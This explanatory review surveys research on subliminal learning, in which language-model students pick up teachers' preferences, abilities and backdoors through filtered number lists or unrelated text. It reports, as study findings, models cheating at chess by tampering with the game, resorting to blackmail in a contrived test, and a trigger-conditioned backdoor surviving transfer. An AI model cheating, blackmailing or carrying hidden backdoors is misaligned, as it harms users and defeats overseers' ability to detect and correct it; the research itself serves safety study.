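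A single unit in a network shows why this matters for the four accounts. Suppose the unit's output is max(0, x − 5), and x is always between 0 and 5, so the output is always 0. Adding 5 inside the brackets makes the output equal to x, which switches on a computation the weights already contained. No added constant could make the output 5 − x, because that requires a different weight on x. A steering vector adds constants like this to thousands of activations at once. It may combine existing computations into something that looks new, but it can't change the weights.

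The steering-vector account therefore fits best if only existing tendencies pass. So does the weak-correlation account, which describes a trait by the system prompt that produces it. The theorem about starting weights covers both new abilities and existing tendencies, because anything the teacher learned is part of its weight change, and the student moves towards that change as a whole.

In an online comment on *Subliminal Learning*, one reader guessed that new knowledge would not pass to the student. The reader expected fine-tuning to "whack" the teacher in some direction, and unrelated outputs to reveal that direction only approximately. That might be enough to strengthen a behaviour the student already has, but not to teach it a new one.

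### The case for existing tendencies

Syla and Li take the same view in their lecture notes, writing that subliminal effects bring out or amplify tendencies already latent in the model rather than give it entirely new information. This is more an interpretation than a finding. In the experiments they describe, researchers tried to plant only behaviours that a system prompt can produce, such as answering in another language, so the results could not have revealed a new ability.

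Blank and colleagues argue that a trait fails to pass if the model represents it only weakly, because the student then learns a vector with little meaning. But they infer that the representation is weak from the fact that steering fails. Feng and colleagues also later got two of the animal traits that had failed to pass by changing the training settings.

More complex traits have also failed to pass in some experiments. Morgulis and Hewitt tried eight statements that a chat model would not normally make, including "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". When the teacher had only a prompt, training on its numbers did not make the student more likely to produce the statement. When the teacher had a steering vector trained for the statement, the student's probability of producing it rose consistently across four models, though it stayed low. Training on numbers can therefore make such statements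 more likely, and the earlier failure was probably due to the prompts, which had rarely passed on even animal preferences.

An early attempt to pass on a backdoor also seemed to support the simple view. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Can You Transfer a Backdoor with Subliminal Learning* reports that the behaviour passed weakly, but the student showed it even without the trigger. A constant push towards the behaviour would have this effect.

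### Learning a random function from word lists

In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student can acquire an ability that its base model lacks. They created a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. This function could not have appeared in any language model's pretraining text. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights learned the function from 50,000 examples and then served as the teacher.

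The researchers scored answers by R², which measures how much of the variation in the correct outputs the answers account for. R² is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for always giving the average output. The teacher scored 0.92 on new inputs. The original model produced four whole numbers, as the task requires, in only 3 of 3,000 answers.

The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. A filter removed all text that contained digits or words from the task's prompt. The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. They also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from these soft labels. The student therefore never received the teacher's probability for any number, whereas the student in Tang and colleagues' experiments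 with soft labels could receive the teacher's raised probability for "bear".

The student scored 0.38 and always answered with four numbers. The best linear formula fitted to the 50,000 examples scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the function's curvature as well as its general slope.

This was the best result from three random networks. For the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas at 0.27 and 0.26, so the evidence that students learn the finer details of a function is weak. But all three students did clearly better than always giving the average, and even a rough linear approximation is new knowledge, since the base model had no information about which outputs rise with which inputs.

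When the student trained on the words the teacher wrote instead of the soft labels, it scored 0.00, though it still learned to answer with four numbers every time. Ordinary text passed on the answer format but not the function, at least with this amount of data.

### Better letter counting

The same Qwen model could already do the second task, though badly. It had to count how often a certain letter occurred in a set of 11 to 13 unusual English words. The correct answers ranged from 0 to 10, and the test used each number equally often. The original model was right 27.3% of the time.

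Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 39,600 examples, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 general instructions, after removing any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. This student learned from hard labels, as in the standard experiment.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 27.3% |
| Control student, trained on the original model's answers | 26.6% |
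| Student | 44.1% |
| Student, with adapters only in the attention layers of teacher and student | 59.8% |

The control student trained on answers to the same instructions with the same settings, so the gain must come from what the teacher had learned about counting. These figures are averages over three training runs. Developers don't normally restrict the adapters to the attention layers, and Dubiński and colleagues don't know why doing so helps.

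The improvement did not pass to a model from another family. A Nemotron model from Nvidia scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control and about 9.1% for guessing. Direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. These results make it unlikely that the Qwen teacher's answers contained a general lesson in careful counting that any model could learn.

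### Can a prompt or a vector do the same?

If these students had only strengthened an existing tendency, a good system prompt might have the same effect. For letter counting, the best of several instructions raised accuracy to just 29.8%, and worked examples made accuracy worse. For the random network, Dubiński and colleagues tried prompts that described its design and gave up to 128 examples. With every prompt, the model's average error was larger than if it had always given the average output.

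They then trained a steering vector directly on correct answers to each task. They added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and chose the layer that worked best. For the random network, they also tested inputs that lie halfway between whole numbers and inputs written as words. The table shows R² for the network with the best student:

| | New whole numbers | Halfway between whole numbers | Numbers written as words |
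| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

The vector matched the student on familiar kinds of input but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. In letter counting, it scored 48.8%, better than the first student but worse than the attention-only one. When the correct count was between 11 and 15, higher than any in the training data, the attention-only student was right 11.1% of the time and the vector was never right.

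The student's ability is broader than the one produced by the best single-layer vector the researchers found, which counts against the strongest version of Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account. But that vector, with only 2,048 numbers, gave the model a good part of an ability it had lacked. The transfer of a new ability therefore doesn't by itself refute the account, because a new ability can largely fit in one vector.

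The comparison also doesn't quite test that account. Blank and colleagues took their vector from the student's own activations and added it at every token, not just the last one of the prompt. A vector trained on task examples might overfit to their quirks, but a student trained on unrelated text never sees such examples. A closer test would be to measure the average shift that training caused in the letter-counting student's activations, remove it and see how much of the ability remains.

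### A trigger and a habit of cheating

Dubiński and colleagues also found that a backdoor can pass through number lists along with its trigger. Their teachers answered in French if a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no names. The rate was still 20.2% for female names that the teachers had not seen in training. It ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% between students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These students learned from soft labels. Another student acquired the backdoor from sampled numbers alone, but it needed 50 times as many lists and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

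The earlier attempt, in which the trigger was lost, therefore doesn't show a general limit. A backdoor could still come from a steering vector, because adding a constant can create behaviour that depends on the input if the model already detects the trigger. For instance, if we add 2 instead of 5 to the unit from the first example, it stays at 0 until x exceeds 3. The teacher for the sampled numbers had its backdoor in a single steering vector.

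The last experiment used an agentic task, in which a model acts over many steps. The model played chess against a program it could beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students whose teachers had random steering vectors, or none, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't in itself cause cheating.

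This is the most worrying behaviour of the four, but it is weak evidence for the transfer of new abilities. The original model already cheated sometimes, and the researchers had used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat. Each student also played only 64 games.

### From numbers to pictures

A trait can pass through one kind of data and appear in another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the 56 Qwen3-VL students trained only on number lists. In 53 of them, the activations for unrelated pictures still shifted towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between the activations for pictures of other things in the same category and those for pictures of the favourite.

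The researchers then used these students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the teacher loved cats, the share of cats in pictures generated from prompts such as "an animal I love" rose by 16.5 percentage points. When the teacher hated cats, the share still rose, by 7.8 points. But students of teachers that loved a colour barely changed the colours in the pictures.

The steering-vector account may explain this. Adding each student's average shift on text to every token of the original model produced the same shift for pictures, but larger than in the student. The generator chooses an animal from the whole prompt, so a small shift in every token can affect the choice. It takes the colour of a dress mainly from the token "dress", so the same small shift has little effect on the colour. The trait passed to a new kind of output, but the student didn't need a new ability, because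 the same layers already handled cats in both text and pictures.

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) started from a visual preference instead. They trained a teacher to choose pictures of one animal, then had it count coloured shapes in other pictures and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. A control teacher had chosen the animal only half the time. Students trained on the shape pictures and the teacher's numbers, then picked one of six animal photographs.

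The largest effect was for pandas in a model with three billion weights. The student of the panda-loving teacher picked the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. The gap shrank to 1.6 points when the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely ones. For facial features such as beards and hats, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

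The panda student also explained its choices in words closer to its teacher's. This held even after Hatami and colleagues removed the animal names and compared only cases where the teacher and both students had picked the same photograph. We would expect such broad changes from the theorem about starting weights, although a steering vector could also affect wording.

### Gemini's quirks

In all these experiments, researchers planted the trait deliberately. A more practical question is whether unwanted traits pass when developers train one model on another's answers in the ordinary way. One reason this matters is that Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) found that most of the safety-related behaviour it measured in Gemini, Google's family of models, was already there after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, before any later training.

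In June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues reported on three of Gemini's quirks in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. Gemini expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

To find where these traits come from, the researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained it separately on different models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted the date and engaged in blackmail. It mostly did neither when trained on OLMo's original training answers, which other models had written. The student showed about as much distress whichever models wrote the answers.

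Filtering did not remove the two traits that passed to the student. Deleting the roughly 7% of prompts that led to an answer mentioning a date had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the date, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts. The results were the same for blackmail when this was done with the 5% of prompts that led to role-play.

This result resembles subliminal learning in that a trait survives the removal of the data that seems to carry it. Engels and colleagues count it as evidence against that explanation because the teacher and student had different starting weights, but this isn't decisive, since traits can pass weakly between different models. They also point out that the student doubted the date less often than its teacher but blackmailed more often, so it didn't simply copy the teacher.

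The content of the data is a stronger reason for caution. Gemini's answers carry meaning, and a filter for a trait can miss mild forms of it. Training on the remaining answers might also make the student behave like the sort of assistant that would write them and adopt that assistant's other habits. The prompts that mattered most had understandable links to the traits. Role-play prompts, for instance, could make a model more likely to act out a blackmail plot. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, but none requires a hidden signal that affects only related models.

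*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* repeats the experiment with downloadable models and makes a model-specific signal look less likely still. Its teachers and students came from different families:

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Student before training | Student after training on filtered answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail in a test | Gemma, about 100% | Nemotron | 5% | 26% |
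| Denying facts that are sensitive in China | Qwen, 44% | Llama | 1% | 35% |

Filtering out every prompt that involved role-play made no difference to the blackmail rate, but the rate fell to 8.7% when another model rewrote the answers to those prompts. The filter for the second trait found only four China-related answers among 20,000, so the student must have learned to deny China-related facts by training on answers about other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that general political content may be responsible.

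Transfer this strong between model families is very different from transfer through number lists and much closer to the transfer of preferences through filtered prose. *Imprinting* (2026) also studies how a teacher's dispositions pass through ordinary task data to students with different base models, and treats this as distinct from subliminal learning.

Ordinary generalisation and a model-specific signal could still operate together. To separate their effects, researchers could train two students on the same filtered answers, one built on the teacher's base model and the other on a model from another family. They would also need control students trained on a neutral teacher's answers, because some base models are already more prone to blackmail or distress.
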